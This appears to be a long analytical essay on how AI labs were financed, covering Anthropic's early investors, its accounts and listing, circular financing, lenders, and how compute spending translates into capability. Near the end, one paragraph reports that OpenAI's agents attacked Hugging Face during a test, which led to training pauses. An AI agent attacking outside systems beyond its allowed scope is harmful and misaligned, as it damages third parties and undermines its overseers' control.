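Anthropic's second round, in 2022, was far larger, raising $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, led it. His exchange, FTX, supplied about $500 million through its subsidiary Clifton Bay, according to the cryptocurrency news site Unchained, which dates the purchase to 2021. That was about 86% of the round and about 71% of everything Anthropic raised in its first two rounds.

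FTX's investment was larger than the $433 million Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in 2023. Tallinn's $60 million would have covered less than two months of that spending. Bankman-Fried was therefore the early investor most likely to have changed how fast Anthropic could work.

It is doubtful whether Bankman-Fried's investment in Anthropic counts as personal money. He directed it, but FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted him of defrauding its customers. Anthropic had already received the cash and kept it. The shares passed to the managers of FTX's bankruptcy estate, who had to sell them to repay FTX's creditors.

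Court filings from FTX's bankruptcy give exact numbers, so they are better evidence than any interview of what happened to its Anthropic stake. The American Bankruptcy Institute reported that FTX held about 7.8% of the company and that the court allowed a sale after the estate reached a compromise with customers who had objected. The estate agreed terms with buyers on March 2, 2024, according to BTW Media, and filed the deal in Delaware on March 22. It was selling 29.5 million shares, two-thirds of its holding, to 24 buyers for $884 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*.

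| Buyer | Shares | Price |
|---|---|---|
| ATIC Third International Investment Company | 16.7 million | $500 million |
| Jane Street | 3.3 million | $100 million |
| Funds managed by Fidelity | Nearly 1.5 million | More than $44 million |
| Others, including the Ford Foundation and HOF Capital | About 8 million | About $240 million |

All the large buyers paid about $30 a share. At that price, FTX's full holding was worth about $1.3 billion, more than two and a half times what FTX had paid for it. The price valued Anthropic at about $17 billion. Because this was a secondary sale, none of the $884 million went to Anthropic.

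The sale shows that an investor can keep indifferent shareholders out of a lab only while holding the shares. The estate owed its creditors a good price, and more than half of the shares it sold went to ATIC, which belongs to Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, Mubadala, according to CoinDesk (2024). DeepMind's concerned shareholders had also sold to Google within four years of the first investment.

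It is harder to judge whether someone else would have supplied $500 million in 2022. Large sums became available fairly soon, as Google had invested $300 million by April 2023, and that autumn Amazon and Google together offered up to $6 billion. But by then Anthropic had been using FTX's money for a year or more. Without it, Anthropic might have had less to show Amazon and Google and waited longer for their offers.

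### "Plan A failed"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. None of the labs he had funded signed it. Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed", and complained that people at the labs worried in private but publicly avoided any step that would address the problem. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company's policy was not to sign petitions.

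Tallinn had hoped that shareholders like him could steer the labs towards safety, but he now thought that competition was too strong for even a conscientious company to resist. He wanted governments to limit the compute that anyone could use to train a new model. In the same interview he called Anthropic much more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, and said that it could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but had chosen to wait. That delay is better evidence of caution than an unsigned letter, though Tallinn did not claim that his investment had caused it.

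If Tallinn's investment replaced money that Anthropic would have raised elsewhere, and did not change the lab's decisions, it made little difference to Anthropic. The main result would be that Tallinn, rather than a venture fund, collected the profit. He may spend part of it on research into AI's dangers, as he has done before.

Tallinn declined a seat on Anthropic's board because he thought it would be a conflict of interest and interfere with his work at the Future of Life Institute. He argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who had once run Yudkowsky's research institute and whom he trusted to represent his concerns. When Hsu asked whether he had gone to Anthropic's offices and told Amodei to stop, Tallinn said he had not tried, because it would not work.

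In April 2026, Tallinn gave Hsu an account of how the race began. He said Hassabis had once planned to build a comfortable lead at DeepMind, then stop and use the time to make AI safer. By Tallinn's account, the plan failed once OpenAI existed, followed by Anthropic and xAI, because people and ideas moved between the labs and none could stay far ahead. Tallinn had led Anthropic's first funding round, yet he included the company among the reasons the race could not slow down. He had little to gain by saying so, which makes his account more believable than a shareholder's praise. It is still his interpretation, since he cannot observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

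By then he had billions of dollars at stake. Forbes estimates that later rounds diluted his holding to 1.15%, worth $11.1 billion after Anthropic's private round of May 2026 and $15.6 billion, about 260 times what he had paid, at the price of its November share offering. Some holders of more than 0.5% face sale restrictions of up to a year. He helped found a Cambridge research centre on threats to humanity's survival in 2012, nine years before Anthropic existed. There is therefore little reason to think he made up fear of AI as a motive afterwards, but his judgement of how Anthropic has behaved deserves more caution.

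Tallinn was more hopeful about Anthropic in 2026 than he had been in 2023. Anthropic had held back the general release of a powerful model, Claude Mythos, and Tallinn called this the first serious counterexample to his belief that AI companies would not restrain themselves. If one lab waited, he said, the others might feel less pressure to hurry. When Hsu asked whether he had helped cause the delay, Tallinn answered, "Not directly." He said that the board had grown, each stakeholder had less of a voice, and events moved too fast to follow from outside San Francisco. He did not think he could make a company do something it did not want to do.

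## Company accounts: corporate stakes, cloud contracts and borrowed money

Tallinn and the others who backed Anthropic in 2021 invested a total of $124 million. By the end of June 2026 the company had raised $141.1 billion, according to the prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026, and nearly all of the additional money came from technology companies and investment funds. Company accounts are better evidence of amounts and dates than investors' memories, because auditors check the yearly figures and shareholders can sue over false ones. But accounts only cover what a lab raised, spent and promised to spend, so they can't show what it would have done with less money.

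### How corporate money overtook personal money

A single deal moved OpenAI from donations to corporate funding. In July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, nearly eight times the roughly $128 million that donors are known to have given. By September 2025, Microsoft had committed a total of $13 billion and paid $11.6 billion of it, according to its accounts. Announcements usually give the amount committed, which can be much larger than the amount paid. In 2025, for example, SoftBank promised OpenAI up to $40 billion but could halve the sum if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

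Anthropic went through the same change in 2023. That autumn, Amazon and Google offered it $6 billion, more than eight times what it had raised in its first two rounds. Amazon has now invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion, according to Hindustan Times. Amazon may add up to $15 billion in three $5 billion parts, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing*, and Google has committed another $20 billion that depends on performance targets.

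Amazon and Google have paid Anthropic $41 billion, less than a third of what it had raised by mid-2026. Investment funds supplied much of the rest. Four of them (Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia) led the $65 billion round of May 2026, according to the announcement on GIC's website (2026). GIC is one of the sovereign funds that had bought shares the year before. Unlike these funds, Amazon and Google also supply Anthropic's computers.

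### 0.09% of the total

The $124 million Anthropic raised from Tallinn and his co-investors in 2021 was nearly all the money the lab had in its first year, but about 0.09% of everything it had raised by mid-2026. Neither proportion shows that these investors were indispensable or irrelevant.

The share is so small because of money raised long after 2021. Before the $65 billion round of May 2026, the same $124 million made up about 0.16% of the total. That round almost halved the share, although the $124 million had still paid for the same chips and salaries. Later investors were also partly responding to what the first ones had financed. The company Amazon considered in 2023 had a staff and a working model, which the founders did not have when they approached Tallinn.

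The large share of credit doesn't account for the possibility that venture funds might have supplied the same money just as soon. Giving full credit to every payment a lab needed to survive also produces totals above 100%. If Anthropic needed its 2021 round, FTX's $500 million and Amazon's first investment to survive, each would get 100% of the credit, for a total of 300%.

Even "nearly all" is uncertain. Unchained's date for the purchase suggests that FTX's cash arrived in 2021, in which case the first round was only about a fifth of the money Anthropic had.

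### What Anthropic spent, and who paid

The accounts do show when Anthropic depended on investors to pay for compute, and when its customers could have paid instead.

| Period | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $433 million | $41 million | $0.09 |
| First half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | $1.16 billion | $0.50 |
| All of 2025 | $7.3 billion | $4.6 billion | $0.63 |
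| First half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | $16.3 billion | $1.82 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion | $16.96 billion | About $1.70 |

In 2025 Anthropic spent $2.7 billion more on compute than it earned in revenue, not counting salaries. Outside funding covered the gap. In the first half of 2026 its revenue was nearly twice its compute spending, and its operating loss shrank to $693 million.

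Most of that compute went into research. Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute bill for the first half of 2026 on serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The article estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion, up from at least $1.20 billion a year earlier. Spending on research compute, the kind most likely to produce better models, therefore grew about fivefold.

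Earlier investors still mattered to that growth, even though customers were paying in 2026. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it must have ordered much of what it used in early 2026 between mid-2024 and mid-2025, when its revenue was far below its costs. A company in that position can order billions of dollars' worth of computing only if its suppliers believe investors will keep funding it.

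The prospectus also shows that Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, only $9.4 billion less than the total it had ever raised. Nearly half of that total came from the $65 billion round, which had closed only a month earlier, so Anthropic had had little time to spend it. The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in thezvi's commentary on the filing, was therefore too generous when it called the company's growth probably the most efficient of any business in the history of capitalism.

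Anthropic's accumulated deficit, the sum of its losses since it was founded, stood at $132.9 billion, but $113.2 billion of this came from changes in the value of convertible notes (loans that the lender can exchange for shares) and similar instruments. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the notes that Amazon and Google had bought became worth more, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss under accounting rules, although it paid out no cash. Without these charges, its losses come to about $20 billion.

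By mid-2026, a shortage of investors' money no longer limited Anthropic's research. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that the company earned more than $1 billion in interest on its cash in six months. That is more than twice what it spent on compute in all of 2023. Anthropic complained that customers wanted more compute than it could get.

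The unspent cash may still have sped up Anthropic's expansion, because suppliers would be unlikely to reserve so much computing capacity for a customer with no money in the bank. At the end of September, Anthropic had $895.4 billion of contractual obligations, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* adds that the company expects another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under deals without fixed amounts.

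### The November listing

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 it first proposed. The banks that ran the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which raised the sale's total from $81.3 billion to $93.5 billion. About $91.6 billion of this went to the company before fees, and the rest went to existing shareholders (Anthropic, 2026).

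Seven chip and technology companies bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately at the same price. They were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. Nvidia was to buy $10 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*. These shares carry no votes, and Anthropic describes the holders of this class as mainly "strategic business partners" on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

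Altogether, Anthropic took in $117.6 billion within days, five-sixths of what it had raised up to June. Investors had ordered nearly seven times the shares on offer, in a week when technology stocks were falling. Buyers often ask for more shares than they expect to get, so real demand was probably smaller. Even so, the public sale did not depend on any single buyer. The shares ended their first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic eleva a 93.500 millones de dólares su salida a bolsa* (2026).

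This money cannot have affected the models Anthropic had already released. If the company still orders computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, what it buys with the proceeds will mostly arrive in 2028, or late 2027 at the earliest.

### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing but has not published a prospectus, so outsiders have to rely on its announcements and on reporters. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026). That one round was almost as large as everything Anthropic had raised by June. In November, OpenAI secured $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). That was less than a tenth of what Anthropic received that month.

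OpenAI's losses grew in the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic made its first operating profit, according to Mint. OpenAI expects to spend about $750 billion on computing through 2030. That projection, which OpenAI can revise, is not directly comparable to Anthropic's $895.4 billion in signed contracts, some lasting 20 years.

xAI's finances are now part of SpaceX's. The most surprising entry in SpaceX's prospectus is a customer. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity in two groups of data centres, according to Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Three years of such payments come to $45 billion. By October Anthropic put its payments to SpaceX's AI business at $120.5 billion through 2029, so the two companies had probably enlarged the deal. Either can cancel with 90 days' notice.

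SpaceX, which Musk controls, is renting compute to Anthropic, a competitor of his own lab, xAI. SpaceX cannot train xAI's Grok models on the same chips while Anthropic is renting them. Counting all of SpaceX's data-centre spending as money for xAI would therefore overstate xAI's resources and understate Anthropic's.

### Circular financing

Critics call many of the deals between labs and their suppliers circular. Suppose a cloud company pays a lab $10 billion for new shares, and the lab agrees to rent $10 billion of computing from it over two years. As the lab uses the computing, it pays the $10 billion back, and the cloud company records each payment as revenue, even though the money came from its own investment. If the computing costs $6 billion to provide, the cloud company has in effect exchanged $6 billion of computing for shares priced at $10 billion.

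An ordinary fund would have to pay the full $10 billion for those shares, so a supplier can afford to back a lab that a fund would turn down. If that supplier pulled out, funds might not replace it, but another supplier might, because it would get the same discount. Anthropic had two large suppliers among its investors by the end of 2023 and four by the end of 2025, so it probably did not depend on any one of them for long.

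The clearest real case of investors' money returning to them as revenue is the November 2025 deal, in which Microsoft and Nvidia promised to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia, so some of the money can return to Nvidia too. By October 2026, Anthropic's commitment to Microsoft had grown to $44.9 billion.

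The investments cover only part of these purchases. Anthropic has promised to buy $110 billion of computing from Amazon through 2036 and at least $114.5 billion from Google through 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Even if Amazon and Google pay everything they have conditionally promised, their investments will total $33 billion and $43 billion respectively. Their money helped Anthropic start buying on this scale, but customers, lenders and other shareholders have to supply the remaining $148 billion or so.

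The cloud companies that supply Anthropic also sell Claude through their marketplaces and keep a fee on those sales. Marketplace sales have more than quadrupled as a share of Anthropic's revenue, from 11% in 2023. The fees Anthropic paid to partners rose by $2.7 billion in a year. At the listing price, Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic were each worth more than $100 billion, several times what each company had invested.

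Circular financing pays for real computing power, but it distorts the evidence of demand. A chip that Anthropic rents with Amazon's money trains a model just as well as one it rents with revenue from customers. However, the supplier's sales rise because of its own investment, and other investors may take the rise as proof that customers want AI. They may then pay more for shares in both companies. Some of that money would not have come if investors had looked only at what outside customers were buying.

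A cloud supplier that owns a stake in a lab won't necessarily provide all the computing the lab wants. In a draft prospectus described in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, Anthropic warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see it as a competitor and have been unwilling to supply all the capacity it needs. The draft also listed $86 billion for Nvidia chips rented through smaller cloud companies such as Nscale and Lambda. The overlap between investing in labs, selling to them and competing with them has also drawn antitrust scrutiny.

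### Borrowing against a supplier's promise

In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure in the United States, although its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of loans behind these plans. Most of the debt paid for chips, and the rest for buildings to house them.

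In the Big Sky deal, a group of lenders committed $34.5 billion to the chip-leasing company to finance Google TPUs for Anthropic. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the group, which also included Blackstone and several global banks. Anthropic's payments under a five-year lease cover the interest and repay the loans. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks of chips arrive, so they are never owed much more than the cost of the equipment delivered so far.

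Anthropic had no long record of steady income, so many lenders would have hesitated without Broadcom's backing. The lenders are divided into groups, or tranches, that differ in repayment order and in what happens if Anthropic defaults.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (repaid before B) | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
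| A2 (repaid before B) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B (repaid last) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. If the racks sold for $15 billion with all $34.5 billion still outstanding, the A1 and A2 lenders would receive the sale proceeds, Broadcom would pay them the remaining $15 billion they were owed, and the B lenders would get nothing. Broadcom's reported maximum loss is $29 billion.

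Broadcom's promise can account for only part of the difference between the 8.5% and 5.75% interest rates, because the A2 lenders also have the right to be repaid before the B lenders. Even the full difference, 2.75 percentage points on $24 billion, is $660 million a year. Anthropic was spending more than that on compute every week by the third quarter of 2026, so the lower interest alone can't have changed its plans much. The promise mattered more if lenders would otherwise have refused to lend.

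The data centres are financed in a similar way. At each of five sites, a project company borrows to build one and leases it to Fluidstack, a computing rental firm that serves Anthropic. The five project companies have issued about $15.2 billion of debt for 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Google protects the lenders against part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent. In return, TeraWulf, the developer of the Lake Mariner site, gave Google rights to acquire some of its shares. The $3.2 billion borrowed for that site still carries 7.75% interest, which Epoch AI attributes to the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

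Epoch AI concludes from this that finance is unlikely to limit the growth of frontier compute in the near term. Lenders committed most of the money before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026, so they were willing to lend against expected growth. The arrangement let Anthropic get $35 billion of chips without putting up that much of its own money. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of computing by 2028, for OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Later lenders can copy the prices and contracts from the first loans.

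Lenders have since appeared willing to take more of the risk themselves, as Epoch AI expected. On October 26 Broadcom announced another deal, worth $63 billion. Earlier that month Bloomberg had reported a $60 billion package, probably the same deal. In that package $18 billion, or 30% of the total, would be repaid last, compared with 13% in the earlier chip deal.

Still, the loans are better evidence of Broadcom's and Google's credit than of Anthropic's. Lenders offered only $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, and nobody tested whether they would have offered the other $30 billion on the same terms. The guarantors' own finances may also not be strong enough to cover a default. If Anthropic ever stops paying, the most likely reason is that demand for AI has fallen. Used racks would then sell for little, so Broadcom would owe more under its guarantee while selling fewer new racks.

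### If revenue stops growing

Lenders will keep making such loans only while they believe the labs' revenue will keep rising. Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its promised spending, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*. Its revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, but grew by only 47% in the third. Understanding AI thinks it possible that demand for Anthropic's products, including its programming tool Claude Code, is close to saturation.

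Tom's Hardware calculated that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year. It would pass $103 billion within two quarters if it kept growing by 47% a quarter, or in five if growth slowed to 10%. Anthropic could therefore cover these five deals after a severe slowdown, as long as growth did not stop, but it would also have to pay its staff, partners and other suppliers. It could cancel the SpaceX contract, but it is committed to most of the others whether or not it needs the machines.

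Amodei said on a podcast early in 2026 that if a lab orders computing for tenfold annual growth and gets fivefold growth, "then you go bankrupt". By November investors had begun to doubt that future returns would justify the industry's spending and debts, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below the investment grade that many cautious lenders require. Amodei said on the day of the Nasdaq listing that he hoped to reach investment grade and borrow more.

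Epoch AI's conclusion is about the near term, so a later slowdown would not refute it. But its main example is a lab whose revenue rose about fivefold within months of the loans. The same lenders might treat a lab with flat revenue very differently, even with a supplier's guarantee. If a lab went bankrupt, the computing hardware its lenders had already paid for would still be usable. Broadcom could take over Anthropic's lease or sell the racks, and another lab could then train its models on them, probably for less than Anthropic had agreed to pay.

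## Measurements: how much capability money buys

Company accounts show how much labs pay for compute, but not how much that compute improves their models. Researchers estimate this by linking yearly growth in spending to growth in training compute, then to growth in effective compute, which also counts better methods, and finally to growth in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). All of these growth rates are estimates, and the one for better methods is by far the least certain.

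### From dollars to training compute

Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI. Other records support both figures. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs in the first nine months of 2026 were 4.3 times their level a year earlier. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that its compute bill would reach $50 billion in 2026, three times the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

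A lab's computing power grows faster than its data centres' electrical capacity because chips improve. OpenAI's data centre capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Over the same period, its computing power roughly quadrupled each year, from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as a unit) to about 1.7 million.

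Only part of this compute goes into training any one model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. Labs have disclosed little about their models since early 2025, so the rate is less certain for the newest ones.

A dollar also buys more computing each year. Epoch AI's older estimate of this gain was about 30% a year, and its latest is 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. At a middle value of 40%, better hardware accounts for a factor of 1.4 in the 5x annual growth, so growth in spending per training run must account for the remaining factor of about 3.6 (5 ÷ 1.4). This is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that training costs have grown 3.5x a year.

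Longer training runs account for some of that 3.6x. According to Epoch AI, training time has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. That leaves about 2.6x for chips. A lab that rents its chips by the hour pays for the extra weeks in full, while one that owns them mostly gives up other uses of the machines. Epoch AI thinks runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects labs to reach that limit around 2027. After that, labs will need to add chips faster to keep up the same growth.

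### How researchers estimate better methods

Nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers usually infer it from improvement that extra compute can't explain, much as economists infer productivity growth from output that extra workers and machines can't explain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the ECI, does this with 1,324 test scores from 179 models. Its equation is:

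C = k × ln(F) + b

C is a model's capability, F is the number of calculations used to train it (its compute), k is how strongly capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. If two models are trained with the same compute, any difference in their capability comes from b.

The researchers first estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each with four models of different sizes trained in the same way. Within a family b stays the same, so any rise in capability comes from compute. The average k was 0.168. They then used it to calculate b for other models and found that b rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier, which has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Each year, a lab needed only about a sixth as much compute as the year before to reach a given capability. The researchers left out distilled models, which learn from a larger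 model's output, because their own training compute omits much of what went into them.

The 6x figure depends on a slope measured from 12 models, all from one company. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives 4x a year, and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20x. The researchers distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it. Their full range is 1x to 50x, from no improvement in methods to improvement that far outweighs the growth in compute.

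An earlier estimate, from 2024, put the gain at 3x a year, but only for pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects later estimates of 3.5x and 10x for the whole training process. The 6x figure also covers the whole process, which may be part of the reason it is higher than 3x.

### Spending's share of the growth

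Spending, hardware and methods multiply one another, so it makes sense to compare them by how many doublings each supplies. If compute quadruples (two doublings) while efficiency doubles (one), effective compute grows eightfold, and compute supplied two-thirds of the growth. Logarithms do the same for growth rates that aren't whole doublings:

spending's share = ln(5 ÷ 1.4) ÷ [ln(5) + ln(algorithmic gain)]

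If algorithms improve 3x a year, the share is 1.27 ÷ (1.61 + 1.10), or 47%. If they improve 6x a year, it is 1.27 ÷ (1.61 + 1.79), or 37%.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Growth in effective compute | Share from spending | Share from hardware | Share from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x (lowest estimate) | 5x | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| 3x | 15x | 47% | 12% | 41% |
| 6x | 30x | 37% | 10% | 53% |
| 50x (highest estimate) | 250x | 23% | 6% | 71% |

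Using Epoch AI's newer hardware figure of 1.49x instead of 1.4x lowers the two middle shares only slightly, to 45% and 36%. The choice of algorithmic estimate changes the shares far more.

The calculation probably understates the effect of money because it treats better methods as free. Labs find those methods by paying researchers to run experiments, which also use compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for the final training of its models and 90% for experiments. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, and $2.9 billion on staff and all other costs except serving customers.

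Cunningham and colleagues assume, for lack of better data, that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year. If so, and if labs had to buy all the extra effort, money would account for everything in the 3x row except hardware, or 88% of the growth. That figure is an upper limit, because some methods came from universities or rivals' publications, and better chips made experiments cheaper. If algorithms improve 3x a year, the true share is probably between 47% and 88%, but outsiders can't narrow it down until labs publish what they spend on experiments.

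Programmers compete to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and interviews with them suggest that each 1% of extra speed costs about $2,500 of human labour. AI agents found their first improvements more cheaply but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. NanoGPT is far smaller than a frontier model, so the $2,500 figure is a poor guide to costs at Anthropic or OpenAI, but the contest does show that spending more on the same kind of search can quickly stop helping.

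The calculation could also overstate the effect of money. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) points out that better models bring in money for more compute. A lab that finds a good method for reasons unrelated to money will therefore soon have more to spend, and the spending will then appear to explain models that the spending only partly caused.

Recent history also suggests that new methods can change the pace of progress without faster growth in spending. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the frontier's rate of improvement nearly doubled in April 2024. Epoch AI reports no matching jump in the growth of training compute, and growth in the computing power of newly sold chips slowed from about 6x a year in 2023 to 2.5x a year afterwards. The most likely cause is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since the first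 one appeared in September 2024, the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason this way. The test that detected the acceleration also detected one in 38% of trials on made-up data that had none. But METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI can complete, found a similar speed-up in 2024.

### Methods that only work at scale

The shares in the table assume that a better method helps a small training run as much as a large one. In a 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, Hans Gundlach and his co-authors found that larger runs benefit more. They estimated pretraining gains of 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at the frontier.

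Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show why this matters. Suppose capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min means the smaller of the two. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling A alone changes nothing, because T is still 100. Doubling both raises capability to 40,000. In this case, growth in spending would be necessary for nearly all progress, even if researchers kept finding better algorithms.

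However, researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they could afford large runs. Labs that expected to keep buying compute had little reason to look for methods that work best with less of it. If compute stopped growing, they might turn to such methods, as some university groups already do. A cut in spending could therefore slow progress more at first than the table implies, and less later.

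### What a doubling of compute buys

Cunningham and colleagues also compared the ECI scores of many models with the compute used to train them. They estimated that scores rise about 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). Doubling compute therefore adds 6.5 × ln(2), or about 4.5 points, which is about four months of progress when the frontier is rising 14 to 15 points a year.

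This answer assumes that each doubling of compute adds as many points at today's scale as it did before, that a better algorithm is worth as much as the compute it saves, and that the lab has the data and staff to use the extra compute well. Scores have risen in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of compute over a very wide range, so the first assumption has held up fairly well so far.

The observed rise of about 14 points a year is smaller than the figure of 6.5 points per factor of e predicts. That figure gives a rise of 17.6 points a year if effective compute grows 15x a year, and 22 if it grows 30x. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's latest leading model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 166 in September 2026, 16 points more than GPT-5 had scored 13 months earlier. Algorithms would have to be improving by only 1.7x a year for the 6.5 figure to give a rise of 14 points.

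The 6.5 figure is probably too high for this purpose. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a comparison across models attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. Comparisons within each LLaMA family avoid this problem because each family used a single set of methods. On the scale used for those families, a doubling of compute adds 0.116 units and the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year, so a doubling equals about two and a half months of progress at the frontier. That slope also fits the observed yearly rise, but this isn't an independent test, because the researchers used the slope to calculate their 6x estimate. A doubling therefore seems to equal between two and a half and four months of progress.

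Anthropic used at least $5.93 billion worth of research compute in the first half of 2026, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware. Doubling that would have cost about $6 billion more and might have gained the company two and a half to four months, plus any discoveries from the extra experiments. The next doubling would have cost about $12 billion and the one after it $24 billion, for a similar gain each time.

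Doubling a lab's compute cost much less when labs were small. The 5,000 graphics processors that Sutskever wanted in 2017 would have doubled OpenAI's compute about three times for no more than $18 million. Doubling Anthropic's research compute three times in early 2026 would have cost at least $41 billion for half a year. An early donor could therefore multiply a lab's compute with a sum that would now pay for about half a day of Anthropic's research compute. Nobody has measured how much capability a doubling added in 2017, so the gains in capability can't be compared directly.

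These calculations measure the effect of total spending, so they cannot show whose money increased capability or whether another funder would have paid for the same chips. The estimates also average over labs that differ in how well they use compute and leave out how rivals respond to one another.

### Limits that money cannot quickly remove

Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded faster than the chip industry partly because they started with a small share of its output. They probably used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to a tentative estimate by Epoch AI. If they began with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as chip production. Epoch AI estimates that to sustain fourfold growth at that point, the whole industry would have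 to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

The supply of computing power is already limited, so extra spending can push up its price. The hourly price of renting a graphics processor rose by about 30% in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause. A lab that spends 30% more after such a rise gets no more computing power than before.

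One of the main shortages is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside an AI chip's processor and feeds it data quickly. Manufacturers join the two in a difficult step called advanced packaging. In 2025, memory and packaging limited the output of AI chips, but the processors themselves did not, according to Epoch AI. By early 2026, this memory made up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% two years earlier, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Buyers can pay manufacturers to expand, but adding capacity takes time.

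Securing power also takes time. A data centre that uses a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build, and developers need permits and a site with a large grid connection. Local opposition can stop even a fully funded project. At least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled after residents objected in the first three months of 2026, according to press figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

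Skilled staff are harder to add than chips. Frontier labs' total staff grew 2x to 3x a year between 2023 and 2025, more slowly than OpenAI's computing power. If researchers can't keep up with the experiments, each additional chip will help less. Economists have tried to measure how far compute can replace researchers, but their results are inconclusive.

In 2026, safety problems also delayed work that the labs had the money and chips to do. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and in August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until August 28, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI stopped more of its training and said it would resume only when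 it was confident in its safeguards. At 14 ECI points a year, a two-week pause sets a lab back about half a point if it loses exactly two weeks of progress, and an open-ended pause could set it back much further.

### If spending stopped growing

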